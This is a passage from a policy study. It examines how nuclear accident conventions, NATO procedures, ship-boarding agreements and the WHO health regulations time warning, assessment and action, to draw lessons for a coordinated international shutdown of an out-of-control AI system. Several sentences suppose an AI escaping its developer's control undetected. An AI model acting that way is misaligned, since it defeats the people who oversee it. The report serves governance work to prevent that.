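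The American expert welcomed this arrangement because it left no doubt about who had to report, and because the accident state knows most about what is happening. If several countries shared the duty, each might wait for another, or they might send conflicting reports in the middle of a crisis. These are good reasons for making the accident state send the warning, but not for letting it alone decide whether one is due. The experts could have let a neighbour or the IAEA raise the matter based on measurements taken in other countries, which is how the world learned about Chernobyl.

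Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a trigger that would have left less to judgement. Under their draft, a state would also have had to warn others whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. The evacuation of Pripyat would have triggered this duty about 37 hours after the explosion, roughly 19 hours before the alarm at Forsmark and 31 hours before the broadcast. Some experts objected that the proposal went beyond the mandate the Board had given them, and it failed.

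The Dutch expert accepted the final wording on the understanding that an accident requiring large protective measures at home would still count. That is one government's interpretation and is not in the text. But the proposal itself would have given a government that wanted to hide an accident a reason to postpone an evacuation.

France also stated that the convention implicitly allows a state to withhold information that might endanger its national security. Australia wanted any doubt to count in favour of notification. The treaty text does not expressly support either reading, so a government facing an accident can choose the one it prefers.

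A self-judged trigger would rely on governments' honesty even more heavily in an AI agreement than in a nuclear one. Radioactive material sets off instruments in other countries, so a government that conceals a release can expect to be exposed within days. An AI system that escapes its developer's control may leave no trace that a foreign government can recognise, at least until it does damage there. This difference is relevant to the incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026.

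### The Assistance Convention

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the nineteen articles of the second treaty, which covers assistance after the warning. Assistance depends on a request. Under Article 2, a state that needs help after a nuclear accident or radiological emergency may ask any other party or the IAEA, whether or not the accident happened on its own territory. Sweden could therefore have asked for help with the fallout from Chernobyl. The requesting state specifies what it needs, or works it out with the helper if it cannot tell.

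A state that receives a request "shall promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms. It must answer, but it may refuse. Again there is no deadline, and the requesting state cannot legally treat silence as a yes or a no. Parties also promise to tell the IAEA in advance which experts, equipment and materials they could make available, within the limits of their capabilities. The agency contributes resources set aside for the purpose, forwards the request to others and coordinates the help if the requesting state wants it to.

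Article 3 of the Assistance Convention gives the requesting state overall direction and control of the assistance on its own territory. The assisting state names someone to supervise its people and equipment in cooperation with the local authorities. Governments would probably not have accepted any other arrangement, because few would invite foreign nuclear specialists into a damaged plant if those specialists answered only to their own government.

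Most of the other articles settle matters that states would otherwise have to negotiate before help could be sent. States must keep contact points open continuously (Article 4), both sides protect confidential information (Article 6), and countries in between try to ease the transit of people and equipment (Article 9). Under Article 7, a state may help free of charge or ask for reimbursement, which it can later waive. When it considers helping for free, it must take into account the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants.

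Article 8 protects the helpers from arrest and lawsuits over what they do on duty, and from local taxes. Under Article 10, unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state may not sue the helpers for harm they cause on its territory. It must also handle and pay third-party claims, and compensate the helpers for their own deaths, injuries and lost equipment. Article 10 does not cover wilful misconduct by an individual.

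In support of such generous terms, the American expert told the meeting that the United States could more easily offer help to states that accepted Articles 8 and 10 in full. Argentina's expert thought the balance unfair, since a country already suffering from an accident would also be responsible for the mistakes of those who came to help. Luxembourg's expert pointed out that a state that caused an accident could send help to a neighbour it had contaminated and then bill the neighbour for it. He doubted that his government would sign.

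Neither convention has a general article on reservations, but a state that joins the Assistance Convention may declare that it will not apply the provisions on immunities or liability, in whole or in part, or that the protection against claims will not cover gross negligence. If a country that has opted out of Article 10, which covers liability, asks for help, the two governments have to settle liability during the emergency, or the assisting government has to send people without settling it. How much time the convention saves therefore depends on which countries are involved, and the IAEA's total number of parties is a poor measure of it.

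### What the two treaties fix

By early 2026 the IAEA's notification convention had 136 parties, including every country with an operating nuclear power plant. Of these, 132 were states and four were international organisations: Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), the World Health Organization, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Kyrgyzstan was the latest to join, in 2025. The IAEA's assistance convention entered into force on 26 February 1987, four months after the notification convention. Governments find it easier to promise to report an accident than to promise immunity to foreign engineers. The assistance convention has fewer parties, 112 by an older count.

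Both treaties have been used since, from the 1987 radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, to Fukushima in 2011. At the special session in 1986, a delegate, apparently Belgium's, suggested that the conventions could be a model for other industries that threaten the environment, such as chemicals, according to an IAEA record.

Only the conventions' provisions on warning and help would carry over to a coordinated AI shutdown. Neither convention requires the accident state to do anything to the reactor. No party can order a shutdown, ask the IAEA to order one, or send engineers without an invitation. Even an invited team works under the direction of the host government, which can ask it to leave. A similar agreement for AI would speed up notification and perhaps assessment, but not the decision to shut down.

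The Chernobyl plant itself shows how much that leaves open. The operators shut down reactor 3, next to the wreck, within hours of the accident, but kept reactors 1 and 2 running for about another day. The Soviet authorities restarted reactor 1 at the beginning of October 1986, within days of the General Conference's vote, and neither text gave neighbouring countries a legal means of objecting. Western governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating with independent Ukraine to close the site and offering it money to do so. The last reactor stopped in December 2000.

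## 1987–2005: Goiânia, 11 September and ship-boarding agreements

### Goiânia, 1987

The Assistance Convention had been in force for seven months when Brazil asked for help under it. Around the end of 1985 a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, in central Brazil, moved to new premises and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137, a highly radioactive substance, without telling the licensing authority. In September 1987 two men looking for scrap metal took home the part that held the caesium, broke it open and sold the pieces to a junkyard. The powder inside glowed blue in the dark. People gave fragments to relatives, and some rubbed the powder on their skin.

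According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), doctors at first took the victims' symptoms for food allergies or a tropical disease. The junkyard manager's wife suspected the powder was making people ill, and on 28 September she and an employee took what was left by bus to the city's public health department. The next morning a visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter from a uranium-prospecting office. The reading was so high that he assumed the meter was broken and went back for another. He reached the health department just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river. Four people died. Monitoring teams checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated.

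Detection took 16 days from the removal of the source, but the Brazilian response began within hours. The physicist reached the state health authorities at 13:00 on 29 September, and they were slow to believe him. By 15:00 somebody had telephoned the National Nuclear Energy Commission in Rio de Janeiro. Its emergency coordinator set out at 18:00 and arrived in Goiânia at 00:30 the next day. The main sites were under control by 3 October.

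Brazil also told the IAEA and asked for experts and equipment. According to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*, the agency arranged for American medical experts to come, sent its own experts and radiation dosimeters, and obtained monitoring equipment from six countries. Argentina and the Soviet Union were among the governments that sent help directly. The IAEA dates Brazil's request only to "soon after" the discovery, which is too vague to show how quickly the convention worked. Foreign help probably made little difference in the first four days, because Brazilian teams did the urgent work and the IAEA judged them capable of managing the accident. It mattered more for the treatment that followed. Doctors expected to run out of Prussian Blue, a drug that helps the body excrete caesium, and ordered more from a research institute in West Germany.

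Preparation before the accident may have saved more time than the request did. One of the doctors who treated the victims had finished three months of IAEA-sponsored training in radiation accidents a few months earlier. The deputy coordinator had read a report on a similar 1983 accident in Mexico, so he insisted on a thorough survey before anyone began cleaning up. Afterwards the Brazilian commission recommended that international organisations keep a set of radiological equipment ready to ship, and that governments change their customs rules to let it enter and leave more easily.

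The convention did not yet bind Brazil. The IAEA's record of the country's treaties, *Brazil, Federative Republic of*, shows that Brazil signed on 26 September 1986 but ratified only on 4 December 1990, and the convention took effect there a month later. Brazil could still ask for help, because Article 2(6), as reproduced in the Irish Treaty Series (2007), requires the IAEA to respond to its own member states as well as to parties. Other governments helped even though they had no treaty duty to do so and the convention's rules on immunity and liability did not automatically protect the people they sent. Governments give up little by sending a few experts, so the lack of a legal duty hardly mattered. Host states would give up much more in a coordinated shutdown, so Goiânia is weak evidence that they would act without a binding agreement.

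### Article 5 after 11 September 2001

The first use of Article 5 is easier to time. Hijackers attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001, and the North Atlantic Council met on the evening of the 12th. Nobody had yet established who was responsible, so the allies declared that they would regard the attack as covered by Article 5 if it turned out that it "was directed from abroad against the United States" (NATO, 2001). President George W. Bush later said that the declaration had taken 28 hours.

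The condition let the allies decide before the assessment was complete. The United States then investigated and sent senior officials to brief them. On 2 October Frank Taylor, the State Department's coordinator for counter-terrorism, presented the results to the Council, according to PBS NewsHour's *NATO Statement* (2001). NATO's Secretary General, Lord Robertson, announced the same day that the condition had been met.

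| Date in 2001 | Step | Days after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Conditional declaration | 1 |
| 2 October | Determination that the attacks came from abroad | 21 |
| 4 October | Agreement on eight measures | 23 |
| 8 October | Agreement to send five radar aircraft | 27 |

Only on 4 October did the allies agree on anything to do. Robertson (2001), in *Statement to the Press*, announced eight measures that the United States had requested. The allies would:

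- share more intelligence on terrorism;
- help states that faced greater threats because they supported the campaign;
- increase security around American and other allied facilities on their territory;
- replace forces that the United States or others needed to move elsewhere;
- give blanket permission for military flights connected with the campaign;
- open their ports and airfields;
- be ready to send NATO ships to the eastern Mediterranean;
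- be ready to send NATO's airborne radar aircraft.

Several of these promises were still subject to national procedures, and the last two committed NATO only to be ready. Five of the radar aircraft left for the United States only after a further request from Washington and a further decision on 8 October. NATO's ships sailed for the eastern Mediterranean at about the same time. NATO's *Week of 8-14 October 2001* (2001) called these the first deployments of alliance forces in support of an Article 5 operation.

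For most of the four weeks, the allies were waiting for the United States, which held the evidence and had to work out what it wanted from them, so the delay does not show how long 19 governments need to reach consensus. They agreed to its requests within two days of the determination. The United States also did not depend on them to act. American and British forces began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October in an operation that NATO did not run.

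NATO made its declaration quickly partly because it committed the allies to so little. It did not require any of them to send soldiers or even open an airfield. A group of host states could likewise promise, within a day of a warning, to stop an AI system if a named body confirmed that it was out of control. That would save much time only if the promise specified who would stop what, and NATO left the equivalent decisions until October.

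### Turkey and the broken silence, 2003

A more modest request split the alliance in 2003. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq and in January asked NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey, Iraq's neighbour, in case Iraq struck back. France, Germany and Belgium objected to the timing. United Nations inspectors were still trying to disarm Iraq peacefully, and the three governments thought military planning would suggest NATO had already accepted a war. The other 16 allies supported the request.

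After another inconclusive Council meeting on 6 February, Robertson put a set of draft decisions under the silence procedure. The German broadcaster DW reported that planning would begin automatically unless an ally objected by 10 a.m. on Monday 10 February. All three governments objected in writing before the deadline. Robertson knew they were opposed, so he could hardly have expected them to stay silent by oversight. To stop the planning, they had to block an ally's defence formally and under their own names, and they were willing to do so.

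Turkey itself then asked for consultations under Article 4, also on 10 February. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), Germany was willing to grant Turkey's request although it had opposed the American one. The United States also proposed moving the discussion to the Defence Planning Committee, which included every ally except France. France had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966.

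On Sunday 16 February Robertson concluded that the Council could make no further progress, and the committee took over. RFE/RL (2003) reported that reaching agreement took about 13 hours. Belgium proposed amendments to the draft, and NATO's *Decision Sheet of the Defence Planning Committee* (2003) opens by restating the allies' support for the United Nations' efforts to disarm Iraq, the point the objectors cared about. The 18 members authorised the planning late that evening.

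The objections delayed planning by six days from the Monday deadline, when it would otherwise have started. The whole dispute lasted about a month from the original American request. The delay did not harm Turkey, since the invasion began only on 20 March and Iraq did not attack Turkey.

NATO records that every member agreed to send the matter to the committee, so France could have blocked the transfer as it had blocked the planning. Instead, it let the others go ahead without endorsing the decision itself, which left Germany and Belgium to hold out without their strongest partner. According to NATO's transcript of the press conference, Robertson said he would have preferred a decision by all 19 members.

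The committee offered a way around the veto because France had left NATO's military structure 37 years earlier, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. That route no longer exists, because France rejoined the military structure in 2009 and NATO abolished the committee the following year. Host states that wanted a similar way around a veto would have to create the smaller body in advance and agree on when a dispute moves to it. Even then, a coordinated shutdown would need to include every host state, whereas NATO's planning could go ahead without France.

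### Two hours to answer at sea

A warship generally may not board a foreign merchant ship in international waters without permission from the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Navies therefore need consent many times, from different governments. Owners often register in countries with low fees and light rules, so permission to search a ship owned in one country and loaded in another may depend on an official in a third.

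In May 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a loose partnership of governments to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. Its members can search ships in their own ports and under their own flags, but many cargoes travel under other flags. The United States therefore sought boarding agreements with the largest registries. Panama and Liberia together had about 6,000 ocean-going ships, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.; Allies Seek Right to Board Ships in WMD Search*.

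Liberia signed first, on 11 February 2004, and the two governments applied the agreement provisionally from that day. A request to board must give the grounds for suspecting the ship. Liberia can then agree, refuse, send its own officers or take part in a joint boarding. The Arms Control Association reports that if Liberia does not answer within two hours, its silence counts as consent, and American officers may board and search the ship. It reports the same rule in the agreement that Panama signed that May. Both agreements are reciprocal, so Liberia could in principle ask to board an American ship on the same terms.

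The deemed consent lets the officers board the ship, check documents, question the crew and search. If they find weapons materials, they can hold the ship, but Liberia keeps the first right to decide on seizure and prosecution.

Liberia has also delegated consent to the company that runs its ship registry, which acts as the government's agent, according to the shipping news site MarineLink. The company has its headquarters in the United States and deals with ships around the clock, so a request does not have to go through ministries in Monrovia at night. It is hard to say whether the two-hour limit or this delegation shortens the decision more.

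In October 2005 governments adopted a weaker form of the idea in a multilateral treaty, a protocol to the 1988 convention on unlawful acts at sea, which covers hijacking and other attacks on ships. By default, a state needs the flag state's express permission to board. But a flag state may declare that others can board its ships if it has not replied within four hours of acknowledging a request to confirm the ship's nationality. It may also give permission for all cases in advance, and it can withdraw either declaration at any time. The rule therefore binds only states that have chosen it, which are likely to be the ones that would have cooperated anyway. Because the four hours start only when the flag state acknowledges the request, an official could also stall by not acknowledging it.

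By 2010 the United States had signed eleven bilateral boarding agreements, but little is publicly known about their use. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) notes that early critics expected the initiative's effectiveness to be hard to measure. The best-known case is from May 2011, when an American destroyer caught up with the *Light*, a freighter registered in Belize. American officials suspected it was carrying missile parts from North Korea to Myanmar. According to press accounts, Belize expressly gave permission to board, but the ship's master refused to let the Americans on. They did not force their way aboard, and the *Light* eventually turned back to North Korea. No boarding that relied on a flag state's silence as consent seems to be publicly known.

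The clause may still be useful. An official who knows that silence means yes has a reason to answer within two hours, and the answer then counts as an ordinary decision. If the clause works well, its effect will not be visible, but the public record would look the same if governments had hardly ever needed it.

The flag states' reasons for signing must mostly be inferred. Panamanian and Liberian ships carried more cargo to American ports than those of any other foreign flags, so if Washington regarded either registry as unhelpful, its ships risked inspections and delays that would drive customers away. Neither country had a navy that could search suspect ships around the world. Each could still refuse any request if it replied in time, and could leave the agreement on a year's notice. They gave up only the ability to block a boarding by not replying, which few governments would defend openly.

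An AI agreement could adopt the same rule and give a host state a few hours to refuse a request to stop a system. Unlike an objection under NATO's silence procedure, a refusal under a boarding agreement blocks action against only one ship. A determined government could still refuse, as France, Germany and Belgium did within the four days NATO gave them.

The larger difficulty is carrying out the shutdown. On the high seas, the state that asks for permission already has a warship beside the suspect vessel, and its own officers carry out the search. Foreign officers have no comparable access to a data center on the host state's territory. Unless the agreement also gave the operator a standing order to act when the deadline passed, a host state that stayed silent could no longer object, but the computers would keep running.

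## 2003–2007: SARS and the new International Health Regulations

Governments once assumed, when they wrote international health rules, that they knew which diseases to look for. In July 1969 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted International Health Regulations that covered cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever.

For those four diseases, the rules reproduced in the WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1971) gave a health ministry 24 hours from learning of a first case to tell the WHO by telegram or telex, and another 24 hours to define the infected area. During an epidemic, the ministry had to report cases and deaths at least once a week, and the WHO passed the information on to all other health ministries.

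But governments had no duty to report a disease that was not on the list, and in 1981 they removed smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out. Even with a listed disease, the WHO could investigate an outbreak only if the government agreed.

### SARS, 2002–2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a form of pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was new to doctors. It first appeared in Guangdong province in southern China. Most of the dates below come from WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003).

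| Date | Event | Days after the first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | First known case, in the city of Foshan | 0 |
| 11 February 2003 | China reports 305 cases and 5 deaths to the WHO | 87 |
| 21 February | An infected doctor checks into a Hong Kong hotel | 97 |
| 28 February | A WHO doctor in Hanoi raises the alarm | 104 |
| 12 March | The WHO issues a global alert | 116 |
| 15 March | The WHO issues emergency travel advice | 119 |
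| 2 April | China lets a WHO team travel to Guangdong | 137 |

China broke no rule in the 1969 Regulations by waiting 87 days, because the disease was not on the list. Since 1997 the WHO had used a Canadian search engine that scanned more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for signs of disease, and it picked up some of the earliest reports of the November outbreak. But the Regulations did not require China to answer questions about them.

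When the Chinese health ministry did report, it said the outbreak was coming under control. Ten days later a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong stayed on the ninth floor of a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 12 guests and visitors. They carried the virus to hospitals in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In Hanoi, the WHO's Carlo Urbani saw several unexplained cases of pneumonia at one hospital and alerted the regional office. He caught the disease and died a month later.

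The WHO issued its first alert after doctors had identified 55 cases, according to *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*. Three days later, with reports of more than 150 cases, it named the disease and advised travellers and airlines on what to look for. It did this without any power under the Regulations to declare an emergency.

A government that wanted help could notify the WHO very quickly. At 2 a.m. Geneva time on 15 March, Singapore told the WHO that a doctor who had treated SARS patients was flying home from New York with similar symptoms. The WHO identified the flight, and the German authorities took him and two relatives off the plane when it stopped in Frankfurt. The disease did not spread further in Germany from that case.

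WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), a report to the Assembly in May, credits the travel advice with doing much to contain SARS. The places that already had cases by 15 March suffered the worst outbreaks. Apart from provinces in China, every place that imported cases afterwards either stopped the disease from spreading or kept the number of further cases very low. WHO was judging its own work, and some countries were better prepared than others. American hospitals had planned for emergencies since the anthrax letters of 2001. But hospital staff in several countries also said that the advice had led them to isolate patients early.

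China's figures stayed unreliable into April. On 16 April a WHO team estimated that Beijing might have as many as 200 cases, while the official count was 37. Four days later the authorities announced 339 previously undisclosed cases. By 17 May the WHO had counted 7,761 probable cases and 623 deaths worldwide. About two thirds of the cases were in mainland China.

### Replacing the list

The WHO had known for years that the list was out of date. Member states asked for a revision in 1995, and experts first proposed that governments report certain sets of symptoms without waiting for a diagnosis. According to WHO's March 2003 report *Revision of the International Health Regulations*, trials in 22 countries showed that this was useful within a country but unsuitable for binding international rules. The WHO then worked with a Swedish public health institute on criteria for judging an event as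 a whole, whatever its cause. The full title of WHO's *Global Crises* (2002) already includes the term "public health emergencies of international concern", which the Regulations use today.

The March report also called governments' slowness to report outbreaks a major obstacle, and attributed it to fear of losing trade and tourism. It described one encouraging exception, a country that reported suspected Ebola as soon as the first cases appeared, got help quickly and kept its borders open throughout.

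SARS gave the revision the political support it had lacked, much as Chernobyl did for the nuclear guidelines. On 28 May 2003, in the World Health Assembly's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), member states called the existing rules inadequate and opened negotiations on new ones. They also asked the Director-General to start using unofficial reports immediately, and to warn other countries when necessary after informing the government concerned. This gave the WHO political backing for what it had done in March, although such a resolution does not bind governments.

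Governments adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they took effect on 15 June 2007, four years after SARS and twelve after the revision began. The experts in Vienna had needed 86 days in 1986, but the health negotiators were asking for much more, including a right for an international body to question governments about events on their own territory.

### From first report to notification

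The 2005 Regulations start with national officials, who sort each event using a one-page chart, Annex 2. According to WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* (2008), four diseases always require notice, even for a single case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. The chart has a longer list of diseases that can spread rapidly across borders, such as cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. For these, and for any other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause, officials have to answer four questions. An early version, the *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies*, gives examples of what counts as a yes:

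1. Is the impact on public health serious? Unusually many deaths, sick hospital staff or a need for foreign help would each be enough.
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? It is if nobody knows the cause, or if the disease is new to the area.
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread? A patient may have travelled abroad recently, or the outbreak may be close to a busy border.
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade? Other countries may have imposed them after similar events, or the source may be an exported food.

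If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. Otherwise officials reassess the event when they learn more. The fourth question is odd because it concerns how other governments will react, not the disease, so a country may have to report an event partly because its neighbours might overreact.

The chart works as a trigger for unknown diseases because its questions are about effects. The 1986 convention left "radiological safety significance" undefined, whereas Annex 2 breaks a similar judgement into smaller ones, though officials do not always agree on these. When researchers later tested national officials on sample events, a median of 82% agreed with an expert panel on the events that the panel considered notifiable, but only 51% on those it did not. Officials thus tended to report too much. This is the safer mistake in an alarm system, but an AI body that received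 many needless warnings might become slow to act on a serious one. Some AI escalation criteria have since drawn on Annex 2.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) requires national officials in each country to be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours. They must then notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment, through an office that is reachable at all times. The WHO should therefore hear of an urgent event within 72 hours of the report reaching the national level.

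The regulations set no such limit on how long news of an event can take to reach the capital. Local staff have to pass on information "immediately", but they first have to notice that something is wrong, and local politicians may not want it reported. The WHO reported in May 2003 that some national governments had trouble getting information from their own provinces. Countries had five years to build the necessary surveillance and could get an extension of two years, then another of up to two.

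### Unofficial reports

Under Annex 2 alone, the affected state would control the trigger, as it does under the nuclear convention. Article 9 adds a second route by allowing the WHO to take account of reports from any source, including the press. Other states must also tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if they find imported cases or contaminated goods that could spread disease across borders.

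The WHO must then ask the state where the event is supposedly happening to verify the report. That state has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and to provide whatever public health information it has. The WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the state turns down the offer, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough. A state can still give a false answer, and there is no penalty for ignoring the request.

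Article 11 gives governments a reason to be open with the WHO. The WHO generally does not share a state's report with other governments until one of several conditions is met, such as the Director-General declaring an emergency or the WHO confirming international spread. An official who fears for the tourist season can therefore consult the WHO early without the news going straight to every foreign ministry. But other governments may lose days they could have used to prepare.

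Under these rules, the WHO could have asked China about the first rumours in November 2002 and expected an answer within a day. How much sooner the world would have learned about SARS depends on whether Beijing knew what was happening in Guangdong and would have answered truthfully.

Unofficial reports would matter even more for AI, because a rival company or one of the developer's employees might know of a runaway system before any foreign government did. A clause like Article 9 would let an international body act on such a report, but the body would need specialists who could tell a real loss of control from a rumour or a competitor's complaint.

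### The Director-General decides

The Director-General determines whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern; notification alone does not declare one. The Regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

If the Director-General thinks there is an emergency, the first step is to consult the affected state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee which measures to recommend. If they haven't agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the committee whether there is an emergency. The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected state.

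The affected state can present its case to the committee, but it may not ask for a postponement to do so. The committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final determination, which neither the affected state nor anyone else can veto.

Among the earlier agreements, only the oil-sharing one came close to giving anyone this much control over assessment, and its member governments could overturn the Secretariat's finding by a vote. Governments probably accepted the Director-General's power partly because the determination obliges them to do so little. The procedure also has two weaknesses. The Director-General has to decide "on the basis of the information received", in particular from the affected state, which may be hiding something. There is also no deadline for forming a preliminary view, convening the committee or deciding after the committee gives its advice. The 48 hours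 limit only how long the affected state can delay the process by disagreeing.

### Advice and stricter measures

Once there is an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations to the affected state, other states or both. These may range from no special measures to screening travellers, isolating patients or refusing entry to people from the affected area. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and the Regulations define them as "non-binding advice".

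The WHO's recommendations should not restrict travel and trade more than available alternatives that would protect health equally well. Much of the text deals with this, because governments wanted protection from panic as well as from disease. Under Article 43, however, a country may go further than the WHO recommends if its measures rest on scientific principles and the available evidence. If these measures stop travellers or goods, or delay them for more than 24 hours, the country must inform the WHO and give its reasons within 48 hours of introducing them, and review them within three months.

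The WHO can ask a country to reconsider its measures, and a state harmed by them can request talks. Arbitration is possible only if both sides have accepted it. A border closure that breaks the Regulations can therefore stay in place for months, as some did between 2009 and 2021.

This would be a serious defect in a coordinated shutdown. Border measures partly protect a country even when its neighbours do nothing, but a shutdown that only some host states carry out may achieve little. Rules modelled on the health regulations would help host states agree that there was an emergency, but each would still decide alone whether to order a shutdown.

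### Acceptance by silence

The 2005 Regulations bound member states by tacit acceptance, without ratification. Under Article 22 of the WHO's constitution, regulations adopted by the Assembly bind every member state that does not reject them in time.

States had 18 months from the Director-General's notice that the 2005 Regulations had been adopted to reject them or file a reservation, a statement that they would not accept some part. A late rejection or reservation had no effect. For all other states, the Regulations took effect 24 months after the notice. If a third of the other states objected to a reservation, the matter could go to the Assembly, which could refuse the reservation by majority vote. Amendments go through the same kind of process. According to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), the 2024 amendments entered into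 force on 19 September 2025.

Tacit acceptance was already in use before 2005. The 1969 Regulations took effect for more than 120 states and territories at once, seventeen months after their adoption, and the official list marks reservations for only three. Tacit acceptance takes longer to start than the Early Notification Convention did, but it reaches the last participant sooner, which is what matters in a coordinated shutdown.

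The opt-out method saves time only before an emergency, since nobody could wait 18 months for objections while an AI system was spreading. A government that wants to stay free to run its systems can opt out, and one that stays silent may lack the domestic laws it needs to comply. The 2005 Regulations gave a state that declared the latter problem in time up to twelve more months to change its laws. The method also needs an organisation whose members have already agreed to be bound this way, and no such body exists for AI.

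### An invented outbreak

Suppose a hospital in a port city treats eleven patients for fever and kidney failure, and three of them die. The district health office considers the cluster urgent, and its report reaches the national health ministry at 18:00 on a Monday.

By Tuesday evening, the ministry's doctors suspect leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that the city sees every year after heavy rain. Three deaths are more than usual, so the answer to the first question is yes. The disease is not unexpected, rarely passes between people and has never led to travel restrictions, so the other three answers are no. With only one yes, the ministry does not have to notify the WHO, but it orders more tests.

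At noon on Wednesday, the laboratory rules out leptospirosis, and two nurses who treated the patients fall ill. The cause is now unknown, so the second answer changes to yes and the ministry must notify. The third answer also changes to yes, because a patient's brother has flown abroad with a fever. The fourth is still no, but this does not affect the duty to notify.

| Time | Step | Hours since the ministry heard |
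|---|---|---|
| Monday, 18:00 | The report reaches the ministry | 0 |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | The ministry completes its assessment | 42 |
| Thursday, 12:00 | The ministry notifies the WHO at the last permitted moment | 66 |
| Friday, 12:00 | The Director-General consults the government, which disagrees | 90 |
| Sunday, 12:00 | The 48 hours for reaching agreement end | 138 |
| Monday, 12:00 | The Emergency Committee meets online | 162 |
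| Monday, 18:00 | The Director-General declares an emergency | 168 |

The process takes a week. Steps with a time limit under the Regulations take up 114 of the 168 hours: 42 for the national assessment, 24 for the notification and 48 for the disagreement. The Regulations set no limit for the other 54 hours, when the WHO studies the case and the committee meets and advises. A government that agreed with the Director-General on Friday could have saved up to two days.

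Now suppose the ministry hides the outbreak. The brother goes to a hospital abroad, and by Wednesday noon the authorities there suspect he brought the disease with him. They should tell the WHO by Thursday noon. If the WHO asks the ministry about it at once, the ministry's answer is due by Friday noon, one day after an honest notification would have arrived. The WHO would have nothing to prompt it to ask if no sick person travelled abroad and no journalist heard about the deaths.

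After the declaration, the Director-General recommends that the port city isolate patients and screen departing travellers, and advises other countries against stopping flights. One neighbour bans flights on Tuesday. It has until Thursday to report the ban to the WHO and give its reasons, but it can keep the ban even if the WHO objects. If the affected government decides not to screen anyone, it does not have to give a reason.

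## 2009–2021: swine flu, Fukushima, Ebola and Covid-19

Between 2009 and 2020, swine flu, Ebola in West Africa and Covid-19 tested the agreements on epidemics. The agreements on nuclear accidents were tested by the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and by a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106 that drifted over Europe in 2017, which no government has admitted releasing.

The table divides each emergency into the five intervals. For the epidemics, assessment ends when the WHO's Director-General declares a public health emergency of international concern. The nuclear conventions give nobody an equivalent power, so for Fukushima assessment ends on the day Japan settled on a final severity rating, and for ruthenium-106 it ends with the publication of a scientific study.

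| Emergency | Detection | Notification | Assessment | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 2009 | about a month, to 15 April | 3 days, to 18 April | 7 days, to 25 April | each government alone, many within weeks | the virus spread worldwide |
| Fukushima, 2011 | minutes | hours | 32 days, to 12 April | about 3.5 hours | 9 months until the reactors were stable |
| Ebola, 2013–2016 | about 75 days, to 13 March 2014 | 10 days, to 23 March | 138 days, to 8 August | 6 weeks, to 19 September | about 16 months |
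| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | about a week | never | 22 months, to July 2019 | none | none |
| Covid-19, 2019–2020 | weeks, to 30 December | 6 days, to 5 January | 25 days, to 30 January | about 6 weeks in many countries | the virus spread worldwide |

Some of the intervals overlap, since Japan began evacuating people a month before it settled the rating. The detection times for the epidemics are rough because nobody knows exactly when the first people fell ill.

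### Swine flu, 2009

In early 2009 a new influenza virus, partly descended from strains that infect pigs, began spreading among people in Mexico. On 12 April Mexico, which did not yet know the cause, told the WHO's regional office about an unusual outbreak of respiratory illness. Three days later an American laboratory identified the virus in a sample from California, and on 18 April the United States reported it to the WHO. Margaret Chan, the Director-General, declared an emergency on 25 April, the first under the new Regulations.

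*Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a retrospective study, estimates that a global alert could have gone out about a week earlier, around 18 April, if laboratories had tested the Californian samples a week sooner and told Mexico earlier. According to the study, even this would probably not have contained the virus, because Easter travellers had already carried it across both countries by then. The study still credits communication between governments with saving time. The flu season was just ending, and no single finding on either side of the border looked exceptional.

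In June Chan declared a pandemic. Unlike the emergency declaration, this activated contracts that several European governments had signed with vaccine makers. The contracts started on time, but the disease turned out to be mild for most people, and governments were left with millions of unused doses. Critics accused the WHO of a false alarm, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced it, though a review for the WHO found no evidence of that. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* records that the April declaration had also drawn criticism for spreading unnecessary fear.

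The alarm over swine flu had some basis. Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020) notes that the epidemic may have killed 280,000 people, though the virus soon behaved like seasonal flu. The paper also suggests that criticism of the WHO's response may have made it slower to declare an emergency over Ebola five years later. An official with the power to trigger an AI shutdown would face the same problem on a larger scale, because a mistaken shutdown would cost more than surplus vaccine.

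### Fukushima, 2011

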